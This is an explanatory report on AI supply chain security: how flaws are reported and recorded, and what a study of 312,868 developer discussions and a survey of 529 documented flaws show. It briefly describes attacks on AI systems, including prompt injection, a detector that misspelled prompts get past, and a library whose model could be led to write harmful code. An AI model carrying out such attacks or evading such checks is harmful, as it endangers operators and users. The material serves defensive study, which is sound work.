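# Security issues reported by developers of AI projects, and what they show about the AI supply chain

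## What the AI supply chain contains and how its security problems are reported

The AI supply chain is the set of code packages, models, datasets and tools that developers assemble into an AI system, together with the sites that distribute them. Most teams download a model that somebody else trained and run it with open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. That software needs other packages, called dependencies, to run. A security flaw in one part can therefore end up in products whose makers have never heard of that part.

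Developers report many of these flaws in public, and researchers have begun to collect the reports. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, gathered 312,868 security discussions from the websites Hugging Face and GitHub. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, analysed 295 formal security notices that mention large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. Nguyen and colleagues define an AI security issue as any condition, hostile or accidental, that undermines the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. This broad definition covers a leaked password, a tampered model and a server that crashes on a malformed request. The official records use a narrower definition, so they leave out some of the problems developers report.

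### The parts of one chatbot

Suppose a bicycle shop wants a chatbot to answer its customers. The work starts long before the shop is involved, when somebody collects and cleans a large body of text and posts this dataset on a public site such as Kaggle. A laboratory trains a base model on the dataset with a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, a code library that does the arithmetic of training. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. A base model only continues whatever text it receives, so another group trains it further on sample dialogues and publishes a fine-tuned model. Others may compress the weights to fit a cheaper machine, or merge two models into one. The shop's programmer finds the finished model on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, where people share models and datasets as programmers share code on GitHub.

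The weights need an inference server, such as vLLM or Ollama, which loads them into memory and returns the model's text to any program that sends a request. The programmer then adds an agent framework, such as LangChain or Flowise. The framework assembles the prompt (the shop's instructions, the customer's question, and a few pages from the catalogue) and, if the shop allows it, carries out actions that the model's output calls for, such as looking up an order. Most of this code comes from a package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. One install command installs the package the programmer named, all of its dependencies, and all of their dependencies in turn.

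*Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this picture of the supply chain as a network S = (C, D), where C is the set of components (computing resources, tools, datasets, models and applications) and D is the set of dependencies among them. An element d_ij of D links component i to a component j that relies on it, so a fault in i can spread to j. Datasets link to models in this way, and models to applications. Models also link to other models through fine-tuning and merging, so a fault in the shop's base model can reach the chatbot through two or three intermediate versions that different people published. The paper lists managing these model-to-model dependencies as a new problem, alongside older ones such as vulnerable third-party libraries that AI projects inherit from ordinary software.

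*Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts the parts of the AI supply chain into artifacts (data, models, prompts and code), toolchains, platforms and applications. Of the works it surveys, 218 (71.9%) deal with artifacts, 11 with platforms and 8 with toolchains. Platforms include model hubs and package registries, where the shop got nearly everything it uses, so there is little research on those sources. Reports from people who use them daily may fill some of that gap.

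### From a complaint to a formal record

Suppose the shop's programmer discovers that a certain request lets the sender run code they choose on the inference server. She can report the problem in several ways, which leave very different records.

The quickest way to report a security problem is through a developer discussion. A developer opens an issue on the project's GitHub page or, if the problem is in a model, a thread on the model's Hugging Face page. Anyone can start one, and it has no fixed form. It may contain an error log, a guess at the cause, replies from other users and a link to a fix. It often lacks a severity rating and a reliable list of affected versions, and the people writing in it may never use the word "security". Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers often raise a concern in these discussions before anyone submits it to a formal database, and they cite earlier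 work in which disclosure through a database took up to 392 days. When attackers hid a cryptocurrency miner in Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, users who questioned the release on GitHub helped alert others to the problem.

Attackers can also learn from a public thread, so many projects ask people to report flaws privately to the maintainers, who run the project. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list the usual terms: the reporter makes a reasonable attempt to notify the supplier, the supplier sets expectations about how quickly it will respond, and both keep the flaw secret for an embargo period while the supplier develops a fix. Outsiders can't see this exchange, and if the maintainers decide that the behaviour is intended, there may never be a public record.

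On huntr, a bug bounty platform for open-source AI software, researchers submit write-ups that demonstrate flaws and can earn a payment if their reports hold up. These payments probably affect what gets reported, since they give researchers a reason to examine the projects that carry bounties. A large number of bounty reports against one project may therefore reflect the payments offered as much as the quality of the code.

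Once the maintainers accept the flaw, they can publish a security advisory. The main collection of advisories for open-source packages is the GitHub Advisory Database. According to Shifat and colleagues, each entry gives the affected package and its registry, the range of affected versions, a severity rating, the status of the fix, a description and one or more standard labels for the type of weakness. A tool can compare an entry with the packages a project has installed, which is hardly possible with a forum thread. But entries have no field for an AI model's role in the flaw, so Shifat and colleagues had to search for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and then sort the 133 affected packages by hand. They judged 33 of these to have nothing to do with language models.

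The most formal record is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public identifier for one specific vulnerability. A CVE numbering authority, an organisation that the CVE Program authorises to assign identifiers within a declared scope, writes the record. The authority is often the product's supplier, but it can also be a research group, national response team or bug bounty provider. The authority with the most appropriate scope has the right of first refusal. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or does not respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a supervising body called a Root. If the Root decides that the flaw is a vulnerability, it must direct another authority to assign an identifier within a further 72 hours.

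Under the CVE Program's rules, a record must name at least one product that is or might be affected and give the type or cause of the flaw. Listing fixed versions is only recommended, and authorities should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so a CVE doesn't show that the flaw has been fixed. Products that share the same faulty code share one identifier, while products whose developers made the same mistake separately should each get their own. The number of CVEs is therefore closer to the number of separate repairs needed than to the number of exposed products. Adding CVEs, advisories and discussion threads together would not give a count of flaws, because the same flaw may appear in all three.

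### Severity scores, CWE labels and the OWASP list

Most severity scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage would follow. GitHub's advisories also label severity as low, moderate, high or critical. The usual published score describes the flaw in general and doesn't account for whether a particular server is reachable from the internet.

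The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a standard list of types of software weakness. A CVE identifies an individual flaw, and a CWE label classifies it by type. CWE-94 is code injection, in which outside input ends up running as part of the program. CWE-502 is unsafe deserialization, in which the program turns a stored file or message from an untrusted source back into live objects without adequate checks.

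The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications has a different purpose. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on application security, drew it up as a list of risks in systems that contain a language model. The 2025 edition has these entries:

| Entry | Name | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Text in the input makes the model follow instructions its operator did not give |
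| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The system reveals personal, confidential or proprietary data |
| LLM03 | Supply Chain | Risk enters through a compromised model, dataset, tool or dependency |
| LLM04 | Data and Model Poisoning | Somebody manipulates training or embedding data to change the model's behaviour |
| LLM05 | Improper Output Handling | Software acts on the model's output without checking it |
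| LLM06 | Excessive Agency | The model has too much autonomy or too many permissions, and harmful actions follow |
| LLM07 | System Prompt Leakage | Outsiders obtain the operator's instructions, with sensitive material in them |
| LLM08 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical indexes for searching documents allow leaks or manipulation |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | The model produces false statements that look credible |
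| LLM10 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use exhausts computing resources or runs up costs |

CWE labels and OWASP entries can both apply to the same flaw. Shifat and colleagues give the example of spacy-llm, a package for using language models in text processing, in which an attacker could run arbitrary code through a template. The advisory correctly carries CWE-94, but that label doesn't show that the route to the faulty line went through template-based prompts and text generated by the model. Some OWASP entries, such as misinformation, would be hard to write up as CVEs. A chatbot that invents a refund policy is a real problem for the shop that uses it, but there may be no weakness in the code and no attacker.

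### Vulnerable, malicious and compromised packages

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions that allows a breach of security policy. A vulnerability is usually an honest mistake, whereas the author of a malicious package meant harm from the start. Attackers often use typosquatting, which means uploading a package under a name very close to a popular one and waiting for people to mistype. A compromised package began as honest software, but an attacker later got harmful code into it, as happened to Ultralytics.

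Under the rules, numbering authorities must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. If somebody has modified a product to make it malicious, for instance by adding a backdoor, they "MAY" treat the change as a vulnerability.

This makes sense because CVE records are designed for flaws that have a range of affected versions and sometimes a fixed one, and whose supplier deserves the first chance to assess them. The supplier of a malicious package is the attacker, every version is bad, and the remedy is to delete it. A compromised package fits better because it has an honest supplier and usually a clean release to go back to. But the authority has discretion over assigning CVEs, so two similar attacks may be recorded differently.

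It is harder to decide what qualifies for a CVE when models are involved. The rules forbid authorities to decide based only on the type of technology, and give artificial intelligence as an example, so a flaw in an AI product can still qualify. But if somebody uploads a model in pickle, a Python storage format that can run code when it is loaded, and hides a password stealer in the file, then on a plain reading of the rules the file is malicious code and gets no CVE. An inference server that opens such files from strangers without protection has a weakness, and can get one. If authorities apply the rules this way, CVE totals will include flaws in software that loads models unsafely, but not the malicious models themselves.

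### The public databases in late 2026

MITRE, a US non-profit, has run the CVE Program day to day since it began in 1999, with sponsorship from the US Department of Homeland Security and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA (2025) counted more than 460 numbering authorities by September 2025. CyberScoop reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, now oversees twenty of them.

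The main strain on vulnerability reporting is volume. *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports 48,171 CVEs for all of 2025. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (IT Pro, 2026) reports that the 2026 total had passed 67,000 by mid-September and attributes the rise largely to AI-assisted research. CISA has responded with a framework for better records, described in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026), but the framework sets no deadlines. The co-founder of one numbering authority told IT Pro that some flaws get a CVE almost at once and others after weeks or months, depending on who handles them.

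Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also received temporary authority to assign CVEs for flaws that their models find in certain software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the conditions for an initial six months. A person must validate each finding, and the company must supply reproducible evidence. The company may not assign a CVE for a product whose supplier is a numbering authority, and it must give other suppliers 72 hours to get one elsewhere. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August record plans for a small group to review scope, duplicate findings and credit.

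A separate body, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NIST copies each published CVE into the database, typically within an hour, and then "enriches" some of them. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, enrichment adds a CWE label, a severity score if the record has none, and a machine-readable statement of which products are affected. NIST used to try to enrich every CVE, but submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff could not keep up, even though they enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has prioritized flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" (NIST, 2026). Other CVEs stay in the database with no scheduled date for enrichment, as do those in the backlog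 from before March 2026.

How AI packages fare under this policy depends on how NIST interprets its categories. Critical software includes programs with direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources, so an inference server might qualify. A small agent library with no federal users probably would not, unless attackers began to exploit it. If it did not qualify, its CVE record would contain only the information that the numbering authority supplied. This makes the GitHub Advisory Database more important. It covers PyPI, npm and other registries, and lists open-source flaws by package and version, including some without a CVE. However, Shifat and colleagues cite research showing that GitHub's review process can delay usable information.

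Some people who study these records conclude that AI projects suffer mainly from ordinary software flaws, which the existing categories already describe. Others conclude that models, prompts and data add weaknesses of their own, which the existing records miss. A third group sees honest mistakes as less of a danger than people who deliberately tamper with widely downloaded packages and models.

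## What developers report: a study of 312,868 discussions

Nguyen and colleagues probably have the broadest evidence on what goes wrong in ordinary AI projects, which helps in judging between these views. From their 312,868 discussions, they read a sample of 753 by hand and sorted the contents into 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution. Most of the issues concern ordinary software. Far fewer concern models or data, and developers rarely proposed solutions that would change either. However, the percentages need some care, because the study defines security very broadly and its sample differs in make-up from the full collection.

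### How the researchers found the discussions

No common index connects models on Hugging Face to their code on GitHub, so the researchers built one. They started with the 687,653 Hugging Face models that had at least one "like" and one download on 20 January 2025. They searched these models' descriptive pages for links and found 8,972 distinct pairs of Hugging Face and GitHub projects. They then downloaded the discussions from both sites, including GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes). Removing 86,421 posts by 36 bot accounts left 205,667 discussions from Hugging Face and 2,022,955 from GitHub.

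The collection includes a GitHub project only if an active model's page linked to it. These projects range from large general libraries such as TensorFlow to small personal projects. The collection leaves out AI software that no model page links to and everything that companies discuss in private.

The researchers then searched the discussions for "security", "vulnerability", "CVE", "CWE" and their variants. Only about 1% of the discussions contained any of these words, and many of those were about something else. One developer asked for help with the OpenVINO toolkit and pasted in a log file that contained the word "vulnerabilities". The researchers judged 80 of the 252 hits on Hugging Face to be about security. GitHub had 23,755 issues with a keyword, too many to read, so they read the 264 that had at least three keywords, along with all 207 hits from GitHub's discussion boards. They judged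 347 of these 471 to be about security.

A keyword search also misses posts that describe a security problem in other words. To find these, the researchers trained several classifiers, programs that learn to sort text into categories, on their 723 labelled examples. The best was a fine-tuned version of distilBERT, a compact language model. It flagged 8,421 posts on Hugging Face and 304,002 on GitHub, across 4,636 projects. Adding the 445 posts that the researchers had confirmed by hand brings the total to 312,868, or 14% of all the discussions. The classifier therefore selected almost the whole collection, and people have read only a small part of it.

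### How well the classifier works

The researchers tested the classifiers on 100 posts that contained no security keyword. They labelled these by hand, and found that 18 were about security and 82 were not. A program that called every post "not security" would be right 82% of the time and would be useless. They therefore relied mainly on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means that every label is correct, and 0 means that the program does no better than chance. The formula is:

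MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of security posts the program flags, and FN is the number it misses. FP is the number of other posts it flags, and TN is the number it doesn't flag. Suppose a program flags 14 of the 18 security posts and 2 of the other 82. Its MCC is then (14 × 80 − 2 × 4) / √(16 × 18 × 82 × 84), or about 0.79. DistilBERT achieved this score, although other combinations of these four numbers would also give it.

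When security posts are rare, missing a few lowers MCC much more than it lowers accuracy. Ghosh, De and Mondal (2025), in *I wasn’t sure if this is indeed a security risk*, tested a similar classifier on 100 issues from JavaScript projects, and it sorted 96 correctly. But only nine of the 100 were about security, and the classifier missed three of those. Its MCC works out at 0.74.

A score of 0.79 is good, but it depends on very few posts. If the program in the example had missed two more security posts, its score would have dropped to 0.71, about the same as the next-best models, RoBERTa (0.72) and secureBERT (0.71). The study also tested general-purpose LLMs prompted with six examples, and the best scored 0.48. These were open models from 2024 and early 2025 with at most 70 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of what current LLMs could do.

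The hand-read sample is a larger test of how often the classifier flagged posts by mistake. While drawing it, the researchers found 116 such posts (13.3%). This percentage fits a total of 869 posts, of which 753 remained for analysis. Some mistakes came from security words used in other contexts, such as a mention of malware logs on a language model's page. Others came from threads that touched on security without reporting a problem, such as a plan to add authorization to the agent framework MemGPT. If the same error rate held throughout the collection, roughly 42,000 of its posts would not belong there.

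That check can't measure how many security posts the classifier missed, and it may have missed many on Hugging Face. In the 100-post test, 7 of the 35 Hugging Face posts (20%) were about security, but the classifier flagged only 4% of all Hugging Face discussions. Chance could explain some of this gap because the test included so few posts, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it.

### What the posts describe

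One researcher read all 753 posts and labelled the issues and solutions in them. A second researcher, who had taken no part in the labelling, reviewed the list of labels, and the team merged, split and renamed them until everyone agreed. The work took about 304 hours. The researchers recorded 1,525 issues, about two per post. The table shows how many times each kind of issue occurred and the share of posts that contained it.

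| Kind of issue | Count | Share of posts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System and software** | **945** | | |
| Runtime incompatibility | 325 | 34.5% | A Google text model crashes on an unrecognised file type |
| Code execution | 229 | 22.6% | A flaw in OpenCodeInterpreter lets an attacker redirect users to another site |
| Deployment and infrastructure | 182 | 21.7% | ComfyUI users expose "more than 1,000 instances to the public internet" |
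| Memory and resources | 162 | 17.9% | Microsoft's Phi-3 uses more and more memory "until it runs out" |
| Communication | 47 | 6.2% | Microsoft's AutoGen lacks a "secure channel" |
| **External tools** | **339** | | |
| Dependencies | 201 | 24.0% | Antivirus software reports a trojan in a package that an image-model training tool downloads |
| External services | 138 | 16.9% | An access token for Keras Tuner has "write-all permissions" |
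| **Models** | **164** | | |
| Output and content control | 101 | 10.8% | A code generator writes applications with "old vulnerable codes" |
| Input and prompts | 63 | 7.6% | An Nvidia chat model marks the user's turn with ordinary text that anyone can type |
| **Data** | **77** | | |
| Exposure | 48 | 6.0% | A Llama 3.3 user receives what may be fragments of other people's chats |
| Integrity | 29 | 3.7% | A downloaded dataset contains "multiple malicious urls" |

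The code execution group includes 85 reports of unsafe deserialization, among them warnings about models stored in the pickle format. Many of the deployment problems come from settings. The ComfyUI users, for example, did not realise that the command they had copied makes the program accept connections from any address. In another thread, a user called the automatic download feature of Hugging Face's Transformers library a "security hole" because it could fetch malware along with a model.

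Developers also reported problems with security tools. One scanner flagged harmless model files, and people could get past a prompt injection detector by misspelling words in the prompt. The researchers counted both under external services, together with outages such as one in Hugging Face's online service for running models. The model category is also mixed, containing both attempts to get a model to write ransomware and models that repeat themselves endlessly because the software doesn't recognise the stop signal.

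These are all developers' claims, and the researchers took them largely at face value. Antivirus programs raise false alarms, so the training tool may not have contained a trojan. The Llama 3.3 user wrote only that the text was "maybe" from other users, and a language model can produce convincing fragments of conversation on its own. The table therefore shows what developers worry about and run into, which will overlap with the real flaws in their software but not match them exactly.

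The percentages also don't describe the full collection. The researchers sampled 368 posts from Hugging Face and 385 from GitHub, enough to estimate shares on each site to within five percentage points. As a result, 49% of the sample comes from Hugging Face, although 97% of the collection comes from GitHub. Where the two sites differ, the pooled percentages can be far from the true shares in the collection. For example, about 81 posts in the sample contained a problem with a model's output. Such problems would appear in only 0.6% of the collection if all 81 posts had come from Hugging Face, and in about 20% if all had come from GitHub. The true share is surely in between, since the researchers quote cases from both sites. Hugging Face discussions take place on the pages of models, so the sample probably overstates the share of model problems and understates that of problems in ordinary software.

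Another team might also have labelled the posts differently. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how often two people would independently choose the same label, because they thought discussion was better suited to building a new set of categories. Other teams have measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, two readers had a kappa of 0.74 when deciding whether an issue was about security. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) collected threads about settings that allow code downloaded with a model to run. Two of its authors had a kappa of only 0.50 when sorting the GitHub issues and pull requests by relevance.

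### Whether a crash is a security issue

Runtime incompatibility is the largest group in the table, though many security specialists would be surprised to see it counted as a security issue. Typically, a program stops because two pieces of software don't work together. For example, ComfyUI failed on a type of data that its framework did not support, and users of a popular interface for text models reported a "kernel failure". Nguyen and colleagues include such cases because their broad definition also covers accidents that make a system unavailable.

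One reason to count crashes as security issues is that customers lose access to the service whether an attacker or an accident caused the crash. Another is that a crash can be the first sign of a more serious problem. A buffer overflow, in which a program writes outside the memory set aside for it, may look like an ordinary failure until somebody learns to exploit it. The developer who posts the error message often has no way to know whether the failure is exploitable.

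But the CVE Program defines a vulnerability in terms of exploitation or a breach of security policy. When a program stops because a developer's version can't read the file she loaded, nobody has taken advantage of her, and she can install another version. If this is a security issue, then so is almost any serious bug, and a count of security issues becomes hard to distinguish from a count of bugs.

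Much of the disagreement is about whether an outsider can cause the crash on purpose. One user reported that a Mistral model produced empty tokens endlessly until the service failed. If a stranger can trigger this with a prompt, they can shut down someone else's chatbot, and most people would call that an attack. The Google text model in the table, by contrast, crashed on a file that its own user had loaded. The study's categories don't record who could trigger a failure, so readers can't separate the two situations using the published counts.

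Without the 325 disputed incompatibility reports, 1,200 issues remain, and the share for system and software falls from 62% to 52%. External tools rise from 22% to 28%, models from 11% to 14% and data from 5% to 6%. Code execution becomes the largest single group. A stricter reader might also exclude memory exhaustion, but the study counts it together with buffer overflows. Without that whole group as well, system and software would still have 44% of the issues and models 16%.

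So the finding that developers mostly report software problems doesn't depend on how one classifies crashes. Nguyen and colleagues also claim that existing AI security frameworks have overlooked incompatibility, the most frequent issue. That claim does depend on the classification, because a framework that covers only problems involving an attacker would deliberately exclude most incompatibility cases.

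### Comparison with npm and C++ projects

Ghosh and colleagues used a similar method on 10.9 million issues from the GitHub pages of npm packages. Only 13,835, or 0.13%, had a tag marking them as security-related. A fine-tuned classifier found 1,617,738 more, or 14.8% of the total, which is very close to the 14% for AI projects. Nguyen and colleagues consider the two results consistent.

The match is weaker support than it seems. Both teams used a loose idea of security. Ghosh and colleagues quote, as one of their examples, a request to move an administration page to a different menu item. The npm figure may also be too low, because in a check of 100 issues the classifier flagged only seven and the human reader found nine, though these counts are too small to be sure.

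Simion, van der Horst and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Beyond CVEs*. They trained a classifier on bug reports from Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, where less than 2% of the reports had a security label. They then applied it to 41,181 issues from four large C++ projects and flagged 640 (1.55%). They also set a high threshold, flagging an issue only when the classifier was at least 95% confident. On the Chromium data, raising the threshold from 50% to 95% increased the share of correct flags from 48% to 75%, and the classifier still found 94% of the security reports.

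A ninefold difference could easily come from the labels and the threshold, although AI projects might actually have more security problems than C++ projects. Nguyen and colleagues labeled 18 of their 100 test posts security-related before using any classifier, so their high percentage depends first on what they counted as security.

The npm data suggest that the AI study undercounts dependency problems. Bots wrote 7,731 of the 13,835 tagged npm issues, and most of those came from Dependabot, a tool that warns maintainers about insecure or outdated packages. Nguyen and colleagues removed bot posts, so their figure for dependency problems covers only what people wrote.

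### How many of the reports are unrecorded vulnerabilities

Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions were linked to a CVE, about one in a thousand, compared with about three in a thousand in the npm study. Nguyen and colleagues see the low number as evidence that developers discuss security problems that formal tracking misses.

They are probably partly right, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. Many of the posts describe crashes and outages that would never qualify for a CVE. Several threads may describe the same flaw, and people often start a thread before a CVE identifier exists.

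Simion and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They gave 232 of their flagged issues, all from gRPC, to an expert who administers a CVE numbering authority. gRPC is an open-source library that programs use to communicate with each other. The expert judged that 52 of the issues (22.4%) could plausibly qualify for a CVE. The National Vulnerability Database listed 11 CVEs for gRPC at the time, none of which matched any of the 52. Most of the 52 were of moderate severity, and gRPC's maintainers had put their security label on only three.

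This was one expert's opinion of one project, but it suggests that public threads contain real vulnerabilities without a CVE, and that most of what a classifier flags is something else, even with a strict threshold. The 52 candidates are about 0.5% of all gRPC issues. At the same rate, the 2.2 million discussions from AI projects would contain around 12,000 potential CVEs. There is no strong reason to expect the rates to match, since gRPC is a mature C++ library and most AI projects are neither mature nor written in C++. The estimate gives only a rough idea of scale, but it is far above 320 and far below 312,868.

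### Growth over time and differences between models

The number of security discussions on GitHub more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and reached 83,561 in 2024. On Hugging Face it rose from 487 in 2022 to 4,773 in 2024. Nguyen and colleagues call this growth exponential, but they count reports without adjusting for the total number of discussions each year. AI development grew greatly over the same period, and Hugging Face only introduced its discussion feature in 2022. The selection of projects also favours recent years, because projects abandoned before 2025 were less likely to have an active model linking to them. Developers are writing more about security problems, but these counts can't establish whether the average AI project has become less secure.

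Base models had an average of 2.55 security reports each, and models derived from them had 1.69. Popularity probably explains much of the difference, because a model with more users has more people to notice its flaws. Google's gemma-2b, which had 23,536 recorded uses, had 80 discussions of all kinds on its Hugging Face page, while one of its fine-tuned versions had three. A derived model can inherit a flaw from its base without anyone mentioning it on the derived model's page, so a low number of reports is weak evidence that a derived model is secure.

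About half of the projects with a known purpose were text generators. Without knowing how many of all the projects were text generators, it is hard to say whether they are more prone to security issues than other models or just more common.

The data are also getting old. Nguyen and colleagues released the paper in December 2025, and the International Conference on Software Engineering accepted it for 2026. But they selected the projects in January 2025, so more than twenty months of reports are missing. The share of problems that involve models may have changed since then, as developers have given models more tools and permissions.

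### What developers propose as solutions

The researchers recorded 697 solutions in the same 753 posts and sorted them into the same four themes. For software, developers suggested replacing unsafe functions, or running a program under an account with fewer privileges so that an intruder can do less damage. For external tools, they mostly suggested upgrading, replacing or removing a vulnerable package. Solutions for models included clearer prompt templates and filters on the model's output. Developers offered very few solutions for data. One project removed personal details from medical texts, and in another a developer recommended a package that checks a model's output for sensitive information.

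| Theme | Issues | Solutions | Solutions per issue | Rough ratio after reassigning solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| External tools | 339 | 289 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Models | 164 | 33 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Data | 77 | 6 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

The fourth column divides the number of solutions by the number of issues. The ratios, such as 85% for external tools and 8% for data, don't show what share of these problems developers solved. A "solution" may be a suggestion that nobody tried, a maintainer may fix a problem without returning to the thread, and one post can contain several solutions to a single issue.

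The ratios are also hard to interpret because the researchers sorted each solution by the part of the system it changes, which may differ from the part that had the problem. In one TensorFlow thread, somebody reported an image-scaling attack, in which an attacker prepares a picture that deceives the model once the software has resized it. This counts as a model issue, but the proposed solution, to check the input and its parameters more carefully in the code, counts as a software solution. In the ratios, the thread therefore adds an unsolved issue to models and an extra solution to software.

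Nguyen and colleagues also published a breakdown of the issues that each kind of solution accompanied, which shows that solutions in one theme often accompany issues in another. Only 28% of dependency solutions accompanied dependency problems. Another 25% accompanied runtime incompatibility, presumably because a different version of a package often fixes a crash. The last column of the table uses this breakdown to reassign every solution to the theme of the issue it accompanied, and the large differences almost disappear. The figure for external tools falls from 0.85 to 0.48, while models rise from 0.20 to 0.39 and data rises from 0.08 to 0.46.

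These reassigned ratios are rough, and they probably make the themes look too similar. If a post describes both a data leak and an outdated package, and someone suggests an upgrade, the breakdown may count the upgrade as a solution to both problems. The real differences probably lie between those in the two columns. The study still supports the narrower finding that developers rarely propose repairing the model or the data, and mostly change the surrounding software.

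Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers treat models as black boxes and work around their flaws. This is sometimes adequate, as it may have been in the TensorFlow case, but sometimes it leaves the weakness in place. When users of the image generator ControlNet suggested a filter to remove unsafe pictures, others warned that the filter might not be enough on its own. Researchers have proposed defences that change the model itself, such as adversarial training, which trains a model on deceptive inputs, but Nguyen and colleagues found that ordinary developers do not yet have usable tools for applying them. In the meantime, they suggest that an AI bill of materials should list a model's known weaknesses, so that people who build on the model know about them.

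## The view that these are ordinary software flaws

Most of the code in an AI system does things that software has done for decades, such as accepting requests, opening files, fetching web pages and checking who has logged in. People who regard the security problems of AI projects as ordinary therefore think that AI developers mostly repeat mistakes web developers made long ago, and that textbooks have described the remedies for nearly as long. If they are right, a login page and a few input checks would help a typical project more than a new framework for AI risk.

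The best evidence for this view comes from *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, first released in February 2025 and since revised. Nguyen and colleagues studied developers' discussions, which included reports of crashes and suspected problems. *SoK* covers only flaws already documented as vulnerabilities, so it avoids the dispute about whether a crash counts as a security issue.

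### 529 flaws in 75 projects

Wang and colleagues searched GitHub for projects with words such as "LLM" and "transformer" in their descriptions, and kept those with more than 1,000 stars, more than 30 issues and an update within the past year. After removing tutorials, books and similar repositories, they had 567 projects. They searched for these projects in the CVE list, the GitHub Advisory Database, the huntr bug bounty platform and the reports of four security companies, and found 4,157 records. They removed records that concerned other software, dated from before 2023 or duplicated another record, which left 597. They read these and kept 529, which affect 75 projects. Most of the 567 projects therefore had no qualifying record, probably more because few people have examined them than because they are secure.

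Two of the researchers labelled the flaws independently, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.65 on the first 10% of the records. After they clarified the guidelines, it rose to 0.91 on another 10% and stayed above 0.8 for the rest. This is better evidence of consistent labelling than Nguyen and colleagues could offer, though two researchers who trained together could still make the same mistakes.

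The researchers placed 50.3% of the flaws in what they call the application layer, 42.7% in the model layer and 7.0% in the data layer. Despite its name, the model layer includes all software for training, running and monitoring models. More than half of its 226 flaws (124) are in logging and operations tools, which are largely web dashboards. Another 210 flaws are in chat interfaces and other front ends. Together, these two groups make up 63% of all the flaws. By comparison, programs for serving models and running inference have 28, and programs for compressing models have seven.

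In the revised paper, the researchers judged 81.5% of the flaws (about 431) to be traditional and 18.5% (about 98) to be specific to language models. The boundary is a matter of judgement. For example, LlamaIndex, a library that connects language models to data, had a feature that asked a model to write Python code in answer to a user's question and then ran the code. A user could word the question so that the model wrote harmful code. Running an outsider's text as code is a very old mistake, but here the text passed through a model first. The flaw would count as traditional if classified by the faulty line of code, but might not if classified by the attacker's route.

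### How the common flaws work

The bicycle shop's chatbot could have any of the flaws that recur in these records.

**Command injection.** The chatbot lets customers upload a photo, and the program shrinks it by pasting the file's name into a system command. A customer names her file `bike.jpg; date`. The semicolon ends the first command, so the server shrinks the photo and then prints today's date. She could have put almost any other command after the semicolon. Programmers prevent this by passing the name to the shrinking tool as a separate value, which the system never interprets as a command.

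**Path traversal** lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is meant to use. Suppose a program keeps repair manuals in one folder and opens whichever file a customer requests. A customer who requests `../rota.txt` receives the staff rota, because the two dots mean "the folder above". The fix is to work out the file's full location first and refuse anything outside the manuals folder. TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models, had a more serious version of this flaw. It unpacked uploaded archives without checking the file names inside them, so an attacker could write files wherever the program had permission to write.

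**Missing access control** lets users see or change data that isn't theirs. For example, if a website checks that a customer has logged in but not that the order is hers, she can change the 41 at the end of her order page's address to 42 and see a stranger's order. Lunary, a tool for monitoring language-model applications, had a similar flaw that let a user in one organisation change another organisation's prompts.

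The chatbot also fetches photos from web addresses that customers give it, which exposes it to **server-side request forgery**. A customer can give it the address of the shop printer's status page, which only machines inside the shop can reach. The server is inside the shop, so it fetches the page for her. The program should check where an address leads before fetching anything.

Resource exhaustion happens when one request takes up so much of a server's capacity that other customers have to wait, as when someone asks for a price list with a billion rows. Limiting the size and duration of each request prevents this.

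**Memory corruption.** In languages such as C++, a program has to manage its own memory. If it sets aside room for ten prices and then stores an eleventh, the extra price overwrites whatever is stored next. The program will usually crash, but an attacker who chooses the extra value carefully may be able to take control of it. PaddlePaddle, a training framework, had a flaw of this kind because it didn't check one of its inputs for negative numbers. Python and JavaScript manage memory automatically, which helps explain why memory corruption is fairly rare in the study. C++ projects had only 47 of the 529 flaws, and 41 of those were in PaddlePaddle.

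The table groups the flaws by cause, using the counts for individual CWE labels in the first version of the paper.

| Cause | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
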